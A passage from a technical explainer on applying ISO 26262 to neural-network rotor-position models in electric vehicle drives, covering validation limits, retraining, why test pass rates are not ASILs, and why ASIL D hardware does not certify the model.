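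Scholz and colleagues recommend the same approach for learned models. The supplier should state the expected input distribution, the ODD limits and the expected performance, and provide interfaces that let the vehicle detect violations during operation.

For instance, a supplier might validate a rotor-position model for a motor with four pole pairs at up to 6000 revolutions per minute, assuming an uncorrected delay of at most 20 microseconds. At that speed, a 20-microsecond delay causes an error of 2.9 degrees. If a carmaker runs the motor at up to 11,250 revolutions per minute, the same delay causes an error of 5.4 degrees. The supplier's tests were correct, but they don't cover this car. The carmaker has to shorten the delay, correct for it or limit the speed.

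Retraining is the greatest difficulty with this approach. Ullrich and colleagues consider validating a general model in advance and then fine-tuning it impractical and insufficient, because the earlier results don't apply to the new weights. They are discussing automated driving, but Scholz and colleagues also expect that a model would have to be retrained and validated again for a different motor.

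The two positions are compatible if the supplier knows the motor and only the vehicle is unknown. A company that sells a motor, inverter and trained network as one unit can fix the weights and validate them before it has a customer. A chipmaker that offers a network for any motor can't do this, though it can reuse the network's structure, the conversion tools and the test scripts for the next motor, but not the results that depended on the weights.

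### Why 95 percent is not an ASIL

An ASIL applies to a hazard and the requirements derived from it. It depends on severity, frequency and controllability, which don't change when a network becomes more accurate. If unwanted torque is rated ASIL D, it keeps that rating whether the model passes 95 or 99.99 percent of its tests.

To meet an ASIL, developers have to work with the rigour it requires. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 relies on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, rather than focusing on measuring software's error rate. If two developers produced networks with identical weights and test scores, but only one had reviewed the requirements, checked the data and documented the tests, only that developer could begin to argue that their network meets an ASIL.

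ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Testing alone can't establish such a rate for software, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of continuous driving without a dangerous failure.

Engineers also can't compare this target with the 5 percent of samples that may miss the tolerance, because most of those misses are harmless on their own. A pass rate is still useful in an assurance argument as evidence that the model meets the requirement that sets that rate.

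### Why an ASIL D chip does not make the model ASIL D

Scholz and colleagues recommend running the model on suitable hardware, such as Infineon's ASIL D-certified AURIX family, which they say enables "high-integrity execution". The phrase is accurate but easy to misread, because the certification covers only the chip and its mechanisms for detecting hardware faults. Some safety microcontrollers detect such faults by running the same instructions on two processor cores and comparing the results.

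Comparing the outputs of two cores that run the same network protects against a damaged circuit but not against a badly trained network. If the weights produce an angle that is 40 degrees wrong, two healthy cores will calculate the same wrong angle, and the comparison will not detect the error.

Chipmakers usually develop microcontrollers as safety elements out of context too, and their safety manuals list the self-tests and external checks the carmaker has to provide. If the carmaker leaves out a required self-test, it can't rely on the chip's ASIL D rating even for hardware faults.
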